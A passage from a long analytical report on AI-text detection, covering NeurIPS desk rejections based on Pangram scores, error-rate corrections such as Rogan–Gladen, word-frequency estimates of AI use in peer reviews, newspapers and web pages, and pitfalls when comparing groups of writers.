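The change does not show that the method became safer for people who wrote their own papers. The chairs scored the FAccT control only on the default windows but made their decisions on 100-word windows, which give Pangram less text to analyze. Detectors usually make more errors on shorter passages, so the control's result of zero may not hold for the smaller windows. Rescoring the same 159 papers with 100-word windows would have settled this with little extra work.

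Still, a whole paper is much less likely to be wrongly flagged than a single window. A nine-page paper of 5,000 words has about 50 windows of 100 words. If Pangram wrongly flagged one human-written window in twenty and the errors were independent, the chance that it would flag half of a human-written paper's windows would be far below one in a trillion. An honest author is at real risk only if the errors cluster because something about the author's style or the file's formatting sets off the detector on page after page.

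### Ten passages and twelve uses

The FAccT control covers people who used no AI at all. The rule also allowed copy-editing, so the chairs needed to know how Pangram treats edited text. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and tested twelve kinds of AI use, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the main model:

- **Clearly allowed:** proofreading and light copy-editing.
- **Borderline:** heavy copy-editing, restructuring, translation, and a hybrid in which a person and a model took turns revising.
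- **Clearly forbidden:** writing from a one-sentence plan, writing a new passage, rewriting the substance of a passage, and AI text with small human edits.
- **Diagnostic:** adding leftover chatbot phrases to human text, and having the model complete a passage after cutting off between 5% and 95% of it.

Pangram flagged the forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. It also never flagged a passage that was 20% or less model-written. The passages were the same length as the windows used for the decisions, which makes this test more relevant than the control papers.

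The chairs' test was also very small. With no flags in ten passages, the true flag rate for each use could still be as high as about 26%. The chairs say the result covers "all of the permissible uses" but don't make clear whether that includes the borderline ones. If it does, there were 60 tests with no flags, but they reused the same ten passages and so give much less information than 60 different passages would. The chairs also tested only OpenAI's tools, so they could not have seen how flag rates differ between companies' models. In the test by Saha and colleagues, Pangram flagged reviews polished by Qwen 3 about eleven times as often as those polished by GPT-5.

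If the errors were independent, a rate of 26% per window would do little harm, because a paper with 50 windows would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of scoring at least 50%. But the 26% can also mean that up to a quarter of authors edit in a way that Pangram consistently flags, and ten passages are too few to rule that out either.

Heavy copy-editing is the most worrying case. Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of the old abstracts that Karr and colleagues had Gemini refine. If it flagged windows at the same rate in a paper edited this way, the paper's score would almost always pass 50% but would pass 80% only about one time in a hundred. Whether the paper was rejected would therefore depend on which of the chairs' thresholds applied. The chairs class this kind of editing as borderline, so it is debatable whether the author would deserve a rejection.

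### The decision table

The chairs chose thresholds they considered conservative and combined them with other evidence. A desk rejection is a rejection without review.

| Outcome | Score | Additional condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection, no appeal | 0.9 or more | None | 77 |
| Desk rejection, no appeal | 0.8 or more | An author submitted several solo-authored papers, at least one of them above this score, or an author had another paper desk-rejected | 79 |
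| Desk rejection, no appeal | 0.5 or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or did not declare any use | 22 |
| Desk rejection unless the authors prove compliance | 0.8 to 0.9 | None | 123 |

About 605 submissions scored at least 0.5 on the smaller windows, meaning that half or more of their text was flagged. About 300 of these still went on to review, so the policy was enforced much less strictly than it was written.

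In a paper with 50 windows, 45 flagged windows mean a rejection, while 44 mean a chance to appeal. deBoer found that splitting a flagged section into pieces could remove the flag, so shifting the window boundaries might change the outcome of a case this close. To check for this, the chairs could have scored papers near a cutoff several times, starting the windows at different points.

#### Whether the extra conditions are evidence

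Submitting several papers alone may be evidence of AI use, since a model makes it much easier to produce them. If 10% of people who submit AI-written papers did this, and 2% of everyone else, the likelihood ratio would be 5, but nobody has measured these shares. Working alone is also common among people outside large laboratories, who may have no colleague to edit their English. If unedited English contributed to the detector's flag, the fact that they work alone might add less independent evidence.

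Another desk rejection is weaker evidence, because it usually depends on the same detector and the same writer. If Pangram mistakes someone's style for AI, it will flag both papers, and the second flag adds nothing. The condition as written also covers rejections unrelated to AI, which are common. NeurIPS desk-rejected 140 of the 657 submissions to the 2025 track under that year's criteria. Elsewhere the chairs describe this evidence as non-compliance in other submissions, so they probably meant rejections for AI use. Even then, a paper by six people could lose its appeal because of another paper that one of them submitted.

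The condition about declarations can penalize people who wrote their own papers and truthfully declared that they used no AI. If Pangram wrongly flags half of such a paper, that declaration gets it rejected without an appeal, while a paper with the same score whose authors admitted using AI goes to review. The chairs can reply that a false declaration is itself a violation, and that none of the FAccT 2022 papers scored 0.5 or more. That is a good reason to believe most of the 22 rejections were correct, but it doesn't justify denying those authors an appeal, since a handful of dossiers would have taken little time to read.

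The NeurIPS chairs also don't describe anyone reading the flagged papers. Agarwal and colleagues report that at ICML, a person verified every review that the hidden instructions caught. Reading would have been less conclusive at NeurIPS, though, because the chairs would have had only the style to judge by.

#### Two counts that don't match

According to the chairs' comparison of window sizes, 12.7% of submissions, or about 123 papers, scored at least 0.9 on the smaller windows. The first row of the decision table has only 77 papers, and the chairs don't explain the difference.

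"None" may mean that no additional condition applied to those 77 papers. The other 46 or so would be in the next two rows because their authors also met one of the conditions. Those two rows contain 101 papers, which would leave about 55 that scored below 0.9 and were rejected because of the extra conditions. If the 77 are instead all the papers that scored 0.9 or more, 101 papers were rejected because of the extra conditions. Some papers may also have left the track for other reasons before the chairs made the table. The number of papers allowed to appeal is also given as 123, or 12.7%, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

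A reader can't tell whether the extra conditions decided roughly 55 of these rejections or 101, which is the main thing to know about them. None of this suggests that the chairs rejected the wrong papers.

### Who has to prove what

The chairs put the burden of proof on authors. They accept that an author could use AI responsibly, by checking every line and using the model only to rephrase human ideas. But reviewers can't tell that author from a careless one by reading the paper, and the chairs think it unfair to make the research community do the work of finding out. Checking a polished argument that departs from what its author meant takes a lot of effort, and the chairs see little benefit in having AI write position papers.

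Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, examines the same problem with a small model. Type A authors write their own papers. Type B authors let AI do much of the thinking and the writing. Type C authors have their own ideas and prompt a model until it has written them up. Pangram rarely flags type A and is assumed to flag B and C equally often, so the probability that a flagged paper comes from type B is about

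share of B / (share of B + share of C)

The formula no longer includes the detector's accuracy. If 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, the probability is two-thirds. Jessica supposes that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, so rejection is justified only if the probability is above 2/(2 + 1), which is also two-thirds. If type C's share rises to 25%, the probability falls to 62%, and the chairs shouldn't reject on the flag alone. They also shouldn't if a wrongful rejection is three times as bad, because the threshold rises to 75%.

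These shares are guesses, as Jessica says, and the result depends on the assumption that Pangram flags B and C equally often. If it flags type C authors only half as often as type B, because they revise more, the probability becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, which is above both thresholds. A commenter on the post who drafts with AI, giving the model samples of earlier writing, reported that Pangram hadn't flagged the results.

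The track's rule forbids what type C authors do, so rejecting their papers correctly applies it. Jessica's model is therefore mostly an argument about whether the rule is good, not about the chairs' use of Pangram to enforce it. The model also shows how much the case for acting on a flag depends on the penalty. Another commenter suggested quietly returning flagged papers to their authors to rewrite. A mistake would then harm an honest author much less, and acting on a flag would be easier to justify, though a conference with fixed deadlines might struggle to fit in a round of rewriting.

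The burden of proof is hardest to justify for authors who used no AI, because they didn't create the uncertainty that the chairs want them to resolve. It's also harder for them to meet. The chairs asked for an online version history with a checkpoint before AI use, another straight after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper. Authors then had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a person had checked its changes. Someone who never used AI has neither of the first two checkpoints. The chairs said they would consider "well-motivated equivalents", which could cover ordinary drafts, but their standard request assumed that the flag was right. Authors without a version history couldn't create one afterwards, and the call for papers hadn't warned them to keep one.

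Authors had until June 15, about two weeks after the announcement, to send their evidence. The results of the appeals don't seem to be public. The number of successful appeals would be the best available check on the 0.8 threshold. If many of the 123 papers complied with the rule, some of the 79 rejected at the same threshold without an appeal probably did too. A low number would be harder to interpret, because an author who sent nothing may have broken the rule or followed it and kept no drafts.

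## Estimating how much of a body of writing is AI-generated

The NeurIPS chairs had to be right about each paper they rejected. Estimating what share of the submissions is AI-generated is easier, because individual errors matter only through their effect on the total. Saha and colleagues point out that a false-positive rate of 0.1% across the 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025 would mean 75 wrongful accusations. In an estimate of the share of reviews that are AI-generated, those 75 flags would add 0.1 percentage points, and an auditor who has measured the false-positive rate can subtract them.

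### Correcting the flagged share

The flags in a body of writing come from the AI texts that the detector catches and the human texts that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Prevalence is the true share of AI-generated texts, which the auditor wants to know. Solving for it gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

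The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978, estimates the share of texts that are AI-generated by adjusting the share a detector flags for the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate. If a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 12% of texts, the estimate is (0.12 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 12.4%. If the false-positive rate is 4%, the estimate is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or 9.3%.

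| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts caught | 1,112 | 837 |
| AI texts missed | 124 | 93 |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 88 | 363 |
| All flags | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Estimated prevalence | 12.4% | 9.3% |

In the first column, the raw figure of 12% is almost right because the misses and false flags nearly cancel out, but the detector still wrongly flagged 88 people's texts.

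The correction works badly when few of the texts are AI-generated. Suppose the detector flags ten of 1,000 control texts. The estimated false-positive rate is then 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The table shows how much that uncertainty changes the estimated share of AI-generated texts at a sensitivity of 90%.

| Flagged share | Estimate if the rate is 0.5% | 1% | 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
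| 12% | 12.8% | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| 3% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.6% | below zero |

Uncertainty about the false-positive rate hardly matters if the detector flags 12% of the texts. If it flags only 1.5%, the flags could all be false positives, and only testing more control texts can show whether any AI was used. A negative estimate means the detector flagged fewer texts than the false-positive rate alone predicts, and auditors normally report it as zero.

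*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to put an interval around a corrected figure. It uses the same formula to estimate how often two reviewers of a paper make similar points, with an automatic judge in place of the detector. The researchers measured the judge's sensitivity on 70 pairs of points and its false-positive rate on 94. They then repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for both rates, so the spread of the results reflects uncertainty in both the judge and the sample.

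Sensitivity also changes the estimate, and by more when prevalence is high. In the example with 12% flagged and a 1% false-positive rate, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 45% doubles the estimate to 25%. Sensitivity is also harder to measure than the false-positive rate, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* had to rely on other people's tests for it. An auditor who doesn't trust any sensitivity figure can subtract the false-positive rate from the flagged share and report the result, here 11%, as a lower bound, because sensitivity can't exceed 100%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* credits this approach to earlier work on ICLR reviews and Wikipedia articles. Its own audit estimates the detector's errors and the prevalence in a single model.

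### Estimating the share from word frequencies

An auditor can also estimate the AI-generated share of a body of writing without judging each text. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) did this for conference reviews in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, using how often certain words appear. The year after ChatGPT's release, "meticulous" became about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence of an ICLR review, and "commendable" about ten times as likely.

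The frequency of a single word can be used to estimate the AI share. Suppose, as a made-up example, that "commendable" appears in 1 in 1,000 sentences that people write and in 30 in 1,000 that a model writes. If it appears in 4 in 1,000 sentences of this year's reviews, the AI share is (0.004 − 0.001) / (0.030 − 0.001), or about 10%. This is the correction formula again, with the word as a detector that has a sensitivity of 3% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It is useless for judging one review, but over tens of thousands of sentences it gives a fairly precise estimate of the share.

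Liang and colleagues combined the evidence from all adjectives, leaving out technical terms. They started with two sets of reviews, one that people wrote for ICLR between 2018 and 2022 and one that GPT-4 wrote when given the papers and the conference's review questions. For each adjective, they counted the share of sentences containing it in each set. The probability of a whole sentence under the human set, P, is then a product over all the adjectives in the vocabulary. Each one contributes its probability of appearing if it is in the sentence, and its probability of not appearing if it isn't. The same product for the AI set is Q. If a share α of the sentences come from a model, the probability of a given sentence is

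(1 − α) × P + α × Q

The estimate is the α that makes all the sentences in the new reviews most probable together, which means the α that maximises

Σ log((1 − α) × P(sentence) + α × Q(sentence))

To test the method, they mixed human reviews from before ChatGPT with AI reviews in known proportions. When the true AI share was zero, the method estimated 1.6% for ICLR, 1.8% for NeurIPS and 2.4% for CoRL, a robotics conference. When it was 25%, the estimates were 23% to 24%. The best classifier they compared it with was off by up to 6.2 percentage points on the ICLR mixtures.

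Liang and colleagues estimated that between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at four conferences "could have been substantially modified" by language models. The reviews date from 2023, so the figures are out of date. The figures also aren't corrected for the method's error when there is no AI text, but the mixing tests make that easy to do. The table's last column gives the corrected figures, which are the true shares at which the method gave the reported ones.

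| Reviews | Adverbs | Verbs | Adjectives (published result) | Adjectives, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRL 2023 | 8.2% | 10.0% | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 7.8% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| ICLR 2024 | 9.1% | 13.5% | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 11.7% | 20.6% | 16.9% | no earlier reviews to test on |

The choice of which words to count matters more than the correction. Liang and colleagues' interval of half a point either side of the EMNLP figure covers only the chance error from sampling sentences. Counting adverbs instead of adjectives lowers the figure by five points, and counting verbs raises it by nearly four. They had good reason to prefer adjectives, which gave the most stable results in the tests, but the EMNLP figure is better treated as somewhere between 12% and 21%.

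The percentages refer to sentences, so 10% could mean that a tenth of reviewers used a model for everything or that many more used one for a paragraph. The estimate hardly changed when ChatGPT proofread human reviews, but reviews that a model had expanded from a person's outline counted almost entirely as AI-generated. Liang's Stanford dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), applies the method to scientific papers, consumer complaints, press releases and job postings.

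#### When the human baseline is wrong

The method does not label individual texts as AI-generated, but it depends on the human reference texts resembling the ones under study. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used it on abstracts from arXiv, which had stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science because of AI-generated submissions. For abstracts from 2020 to 2022, the method estimated an AI share of 1.9% for ordinary papers and 13.1% for review papers, evidently because the adjectives used to survey a field overlap with those that models often use. Pangram flagged none of these abstracts.

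Elazar and Antoniak therefore applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the word-based estimates, using a separate baseline for each kind of paper. They left Pangram's figures uncorrected, which seems fair because its control was clean.

| Computer-science papers | Words, corrected, 2023 | Pangram, 2023 | Words, corrected, 2025 | Pangram, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review papers | 12.9% | 7.4% | 28.2% | 43.3% |
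| Other papers | 6.2% | 2.7% | 18.9% | 23.3% |

Both methods estimate a higher AI share for review papers than for other papers, and both show a steep rise, but their estimates for review papers in 2025 differ by 15 points. The word-based method may be missing text from newer models, which overuse different words. Pangram's figures for review papers come from a small sample, since Elazar and Antoniak scored only 100 papers a month in each discipline and most of those weren't reviews. They also counted the label "Possibly AI" as AI, which raises Pangram's share.

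Several later methods deal with these weaknesses. *Beyond Via* (2026) allows for several models, each with its own word frequencies, and finds the mixture that best fits the observed frequencies. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compares a single human baseline with separate ones for each country and field.

Another method needs no AI-written examples. It projects a word's frequency forward from the years before ChatGPT and measures the excess. If a word should appear in 1% of abstracts but appears in 6%, a model must have processed at least 5% of them. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) explains that this is a lower bound because every excess occurrence must be in an abstract that a model processed. That stops being true if people pick up the word from reading AI text, which becomes more likely every year. The same paper cites an analysis of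 1.19 million biomedical papers in which 89% of those from December 2025 showed vocabulary typical of language models. This figure can't be compared with the 28% above, because one lightly edited paragraph could be enough to count a whole paper.

### Peer reviews

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those for rejected papers, so several groups have audited them with different tools. The ICLR 2023 reviews predate ChatGPT because reviewers write in the autumn before each conference.

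Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a classifier on ICLR reviews from 2021 and reviews generated by a DeepSeek model. They then ran it unchanged on the reviews of about 500 papers from each later year, and did the same for the journal Nature Communications with a second classifier. Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025), in *Gen-Review*, ran Binoculars on all 124,615 reviews from ICLR 2018 to 2025. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, scored every ICLR 2026 review with EditLens and used the 2022 reviews as a control. None of the three studies corrected the flagged share for detector errors.

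| ICLR | Word frequencies (share of sentences) | Shen and Wang | Binoculars | Pangram, "fully AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 2023 | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | |
| 2024 | 10.6% | 7.3% | 0.8% | |
| 2025 | | 20.0% | 0.7% | |
| 2026 | | | | 21% |

#### Binoculars and the missing reviews

Binoculars flagged 6 of 32,700 reviews from 2019 to 2022, when no chatbot could have written them. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 0.02%. Demetrio and colleagues rightly warn that the tool could lead to false accusations, but six false positives add negligible error to the total.

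The threshold was supposed to give a false-positive rate of 1%, but the measured rate on reviews was about fifty times lower. An auditor who trusted the nominal rate would have subtracted 1% from the 0.7% flagged in 2025 and concluded that nobody was using AI. The measured rate implies that nearly all of the 327 flags that year were correct.

The main problem is sensitivity, the share of AI-generated reviews that a detector catches. Binoculars caught 100% of the 81,850 reviews that Demetrio and colleagues had generated with a GPT-4o tool and simple prompts. If it caught real AI reviews equally well, the AI share in 2025 would be 0.7%, but the estimate from Shen and Wang's classifier is near 20%. Binoculars' results would match that estimate only if it caught 3% to 4% of AI reviews. It caught about a fifth of the fully generated reviews that Saha and colleagues tested, and at that rate the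 estimate for 2025 would be 3.4%.

The trend is also misleading. The share that Binoculars flagged fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, while the share flagged by the other classifier nearly tripled. Reviewers had probably moved to models and prompts whose output Binoculars detects less often. An auditor who assumes that a detector's sensitivity stays constant can mistake a change of models for a decline in AI use.

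#### The classifier trained on 2021 reviews

Shen and Wang flagged 392 of 1,961 ICLR reviews in 2025 (20.0%) and 50 of 406 at Nature Communications (12.3%). Among their control reviews, from 2022 and 2023, the classifiers flagged only 2 of 3,824 at ICLR and 1 of 635 at the journal. Even if the false-positive rates were at their upper limits, 0.16% and 0.75%, correcting for them would lower the ICLR figure by about 0.1 percentage points and the journal's by less than one. Sampling error is larger, at least for the journal, where the 95% interval runs from 9.5% to 15.9%.

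Shen and Wang don't have a good measure of their classifiers' sensitivity. They report that the classifiers labelled every 2021 review correctly, but they trained the classifiers on that year's reviews, and all the AI reviews came from one model and one prompt. Nakajima and Mizuno's tests on abstracts showed how badly such a classifier can do on text from other models. If Shen and Wang's classifiers caught 70% of real AI reviews, the corrected shares would be 28% for ICLR and 17% for Nature Communications. Shen and Wang say their figures probably understate AI assistance.

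#### Pangram's 21%

Emi reports that EditLens labelled 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and over half as having some AI involvement. His post rounds the total to 70,000, which would make the fully AI-generated share 23%. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, summarising a report in Nature, gives a total of 75,800, which matches the 21%.

False positives on unaided human writing can't explain this result. *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports that the detector marked 12 of more than 10,000 control reviews from 2022 as AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated. This puts the upper limit on the false-positive rate for the "fully AI-generated" label at about 0.03%, or 23 of the 75,800 reviews.

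Polished reviews are a more plausible source of error, since ICLR allowed reviewers to use models for spelling and grammar. In the extreme case where every reviewer who hadn't generated a review had polished one, the false-positive rate would be the 3.1% that Saha and colleagues found for polished reviews. With perfect sensitivity, the estimate would then fall to (0.21 − 0.031) / (1 − 0.031), or 18.5%. Accounting for generated reviews that the detector missed would raise the estimate. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a commentary on the results, mentions that some reviews clearly written by a model went unflagged. If the detector caught 90% of generated reviews and no reviews were polished, the estimate would be 23%.

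So detection errors change the estimate by two or three percentage points. The definition of AI use can change it much more, which is probably why Sem-Detect classified only 5% of a sample of these reviews as AI-generated.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) set the threshold of a detector called MELD so that it flagged 0.1% of 110,080 reviews from before 2023. At that threshold, MELD caught all 5,000 AI-generated reviews it was tested on and flagged roughly 45% of the reviews from ICLR 2026. The usual correction for detector errors would put the AI share of the ICLR reviews at roughly 45% as well.

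But MELD also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had polished. If an audit counts only generated reviews as AI, the right false-positive rate depends on how many of the other reviewers used a model to polish theirs, which nobody knows. If none did, the estimate is 45%. If all did, it is (0.45 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395), or 9%. The control set can't narrow this range, despite its size, because it contains no polished reviews. An auditor with this detector could report that models contributed to the wording of about 45% of the reviews, but would need another method to find out how many they wrote.

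### Newspapers

The largest audit of American newspapers so far collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 papers had published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram 2.0 on all of them. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human and others AI-written. Together that makes 9.1%, which they report without correction. (Two of the researchers work at Pangram.)

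Pangram flagged five of the 5,029 control opinion pieces from before December 2022, a false-positive rate of 0.10% with an interval of 0.04% to 0.23%. Subtracting the top of that interval lowers the estimate to 8.9%. If Pangram caught 90% of AI-generated pieces, the estimate would rise to 10%.

The control is a poor match, though, because it comes from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, while most of the audited articles are local news, including sports results and weather reports that may follow a template. Even if the false-positive rate on such writing were ten times higher, at 1%, the estimate would still be at least 8.2%.

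A second data set makes a much higher false positive rate unlikely. Russell and colleagues picked ten reporters with several flagged articles and collected 20,132 articles from their careers. Pangram flagged almost none of those published before ChatGPT and 40% of those from 2025. If the reporters' style or their newspapers' formats were causing false positives, Pangram should have flagged the old articles too.

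Language is another possible source of error. Pangram flagged 31% of the articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, and 8.0% of those in English. When Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, more articles went from flagged to unflagged than the reverse, which suggests that translation alone doesn't explain the gap. Only about 5% of the articles weren't in English, so even if every flag on them were wrong, the total would fall no lower than 7.6%.

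#### What 88% agreement means

Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. They counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI.

| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

The two detectors agreed on 882 of the 1,000 articles (88.2%). This rate doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows who wrote the articles and both detectors can make the same mistake. It also depends on the sample's even split between human-labelled and AI-labelled articles. In the full collection, human-labelled articles outnumber AI-labelled ones by about 17 to 1, and the detectors nearly always agree on the human-labelled ones, so their agreement rate would be about 97%.

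The table is more useful for estimating what GPTZero would have reported. Excluding Pangram's "mixed" articles, which the comparison didn't cover, GPTZero would flag 78.4% of the 5.2% of articles that Pangram labels AI and 2% of the 90.9% that it labels human. In total, GPTZero would flag 5.9% of all articles, close to Pangram's 5.2%, but nearly a third of those flags would fall on articles that Pangram labels human. The two tools would therefore give similar totals but flag quite different sets of articles.

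The disagreements also give a rough idea of how wrong the 9.1% could be. If GPTZero were right about all 108 articles that only Pangram flagged, the total would fall to about 8%. If GPTZero were right about the ten that only it flagged, the total would rise to about 11%. Both calculations assume that the "mixed" labels are correct.

The share is probably higher now. In a set that Desai and colleagues used to compare detectors, Pangram 4.1 labelled 188 of 1,000 US news articles and op-eds from November 10–11, 2026 as AI. That is about double the 2025 figure, but a set built for testing detectors may not represent newspapers in general.

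#### A 25-fold rise from almost nothing

Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on 44,803 opinion pieces from the three national papers. The flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, which they describe as a 25-fold increase. The 2022 share equals the false-positive rate they measured on opinion pieces from before ChatGPT, so most or all of it is probably error. Correcting for that error brings the 2022 share to about zero, which makes the 25-fold figure meaningless. The correction hardly changes the rise of about 3.3 percentage points, because it subtracts the same small error rate from both years.

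## Comparing AI use between groups of writers

Correcting for false positives barely changed the rise in flagged opinion pieces, because the same small error rate applied to every year. Groups of writers are harder to compare than years, because a detector can have a different error rate for each group, which then looks like a difference in AI use.

### How unequal errors distort a comparison

Suppose that two groups each have a model write 10% of their texts, and that a detector catches 90% of the AI texts in both. It wrongly flags 0.5% of the first group's human texts and 5% of the second group's. The flagged shares are

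first group: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.005 = 9.5%

second group: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

The second group seems to use AI 43% more than the first, although both use it equally. If half of each group's texts were AI-written, the flagged shares would be 45.3% and 47.5%, and the second group would seem to use AI only 5% more. Unequal false-positive rates therefore distort the comparison most where AI use is rare.

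Unequal sensitivity distorts comparisons at any level of use. It can hide a real difference or reverse it, as in these invented cases with a false-positive rate of 1% for everyone:

| Case | Group | True AI share | Sensitivity | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference hidden | A | 20% | 45% | 9.8% |
| | B | 10% | 90% | 9.9% |
| Difference reversed | C | 15% | 45% | 7.6% |
| | D | 10% | 90% | 9.9% |

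Sensitivity can differ this much if the groups use different language models. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram 3.3.2 labelled 6.5% of abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 as fully human, compared with 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer. If a fifth of abstracts in each of two countries were AI-rewritten, all with GPT-5 in one and all with Muse-Glimmer in the other, Pangram would flag about 19% of abstracts in the first and 4% in the second.

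### Correcting each group separately

The remedy is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to each group with that group's own error rates. In the first example, this gives

first group: (0.0945 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005) = 10%

second group: (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 10%

The false-positive rates have to come from texts that members of each group wrote before ChatGPT, and the samples need to be fairly large. If the detector flags 25 of 500 control texts from the second group, its false-positive rate for that group could be anywhere from 3.3% to 7.3%. The corrected AI share then ranges from 7.5% to 11.8%, which is too wide to rule out a modest difference between the groups. The detector's sensitivity also has to be measured separately for each group, using the models its members use, and the auditor often doesn't know which models those are.

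An auditor who can't measure a detector's sensitivity for each group can still calculate how much its error rates would have to differ between groups to produce the observed gap if both used AI equally. If a difference that large is implausible, the groups probably do differ in AI use.

Group-specific correction also assumes that each group's human writing hasn't changed in ways that affect the detector's results since the control texts were written. Nobody can check this directly, because there are hardly any large collections of recent text that is certainly human.

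### Whether human style has changed

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, avoided this problem by treating 2010 as the year language models spread. They trained detectors on that year's abstracts from the preprint server arXiv and AI rewrites of them, then tested the detectors on human abstracts up to 2020. Their neural classifier wrongly flagged 14.1% of the human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020. The word-frequency method that Liang and colleagues used on peer reviews put the AI-written share of sentences at 2.3% in 2010 and 15.1% in 2020, although the true share was about zero.

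Some of that drift probably reflects a change in who posts to arXiv, where computer science grew quickly over the decade. Controls matched by field would remove that part. Old controls are still risky, because an auditor who used them to compare a fast-changing field with a stable one would find a difference in AI use that didn't exist.

Ren and colleagues then trained detectors on 2020 abstracts and ran them on real abstracts from 2023 and 2025. Their ordinary classifiers estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as the rise estimated by a method that adapts to unlabelled current text. The true rise is unknown, and the adaptive method's estimate may be too low because it catches less AI text. Pangram 3.3.2's estimate was close to the lower one, which suggests that a detector with much more training data can handle a few years of drift in the text.

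#### People talking like ChatGPT

Language models may also be changing how people write. The best evidence comes from unscripted speech, where nobody can paste in a model's words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts screened for unscripted talk. It compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above the level expected from its comparison words some 13 to 18 months after the release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found AI-associated words rising in unscripted spoken English, and gives the influence of AI as a plausible explanation.

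In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot instructed to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. This shows that people pick up a chatbot's words quickly, but not how long they keep them.

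These changes in people's own word use are small compared with the effect of people writing with models. Among the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, the median peak in podcasts was about 50% above the expected level. In ICLR reviews, "meticulous" became about 35 times as common, and a 50% rise in human use could explain very little of that increase.

Drift could still matter for comparisons because it differs between groups. "Delve" rose by 44% in science and technology podcasts but fell by 7% in sports podcasts. If writing follows the same pattern, a control from before ChatGPT will be further out of date for scientists than for sports reporters.

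#### Writers avoiding AI's words

Human style can also become less like AI's. In the last six months of the podcast data, "delve" was 15% below the expected level in science and technology, and 35% below it in a sample covering all topics. The fall began around the time the word became widely known as a sign of AI. Some writers who fear detectors, such as the ghostwriter Sally McGraw, have stopped using em dashes. If one group avoids such features more than another, its false-positive rate will have fallen further since the control period, and the correction will subtract too much from its flagged share.

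There is little evidence on how often writers change their behaviour when they expect to be checked for AI use. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which writers who had been told that software would scan for AI did not differ from other writers on any measure of behaviour or style. But both groups relied heavily on a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about people who write without one.

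An auditor can at least check whether each group's false-positive rate was changing before ChatGPT by measuring it on text from several earlier years. If the rate was rising in one group and flat in the other, a single average for the whole control period will distort the comparison.

### A quarter of web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, published in October 2026, corrects for errors group by group on a much larger scale. The researchers sampled 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains across 71 snapshots of the web, from January 2019 to August 2026, excluding pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. For each snapshot, they sampled up to 20,000 domains from six tiers of centrality, a measure based on how many well-connected domains link to a site. They then weighted the results to represent all eligible pages.

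The study used the open Pangram model on every page and Binoculars on pages containing English. Its statistical model took false-positive rates from the control snapshots and let them vary by language, domain type, centrality and length. It took sensitivity from labelled benchmarks and let it vary only between English and other languages.

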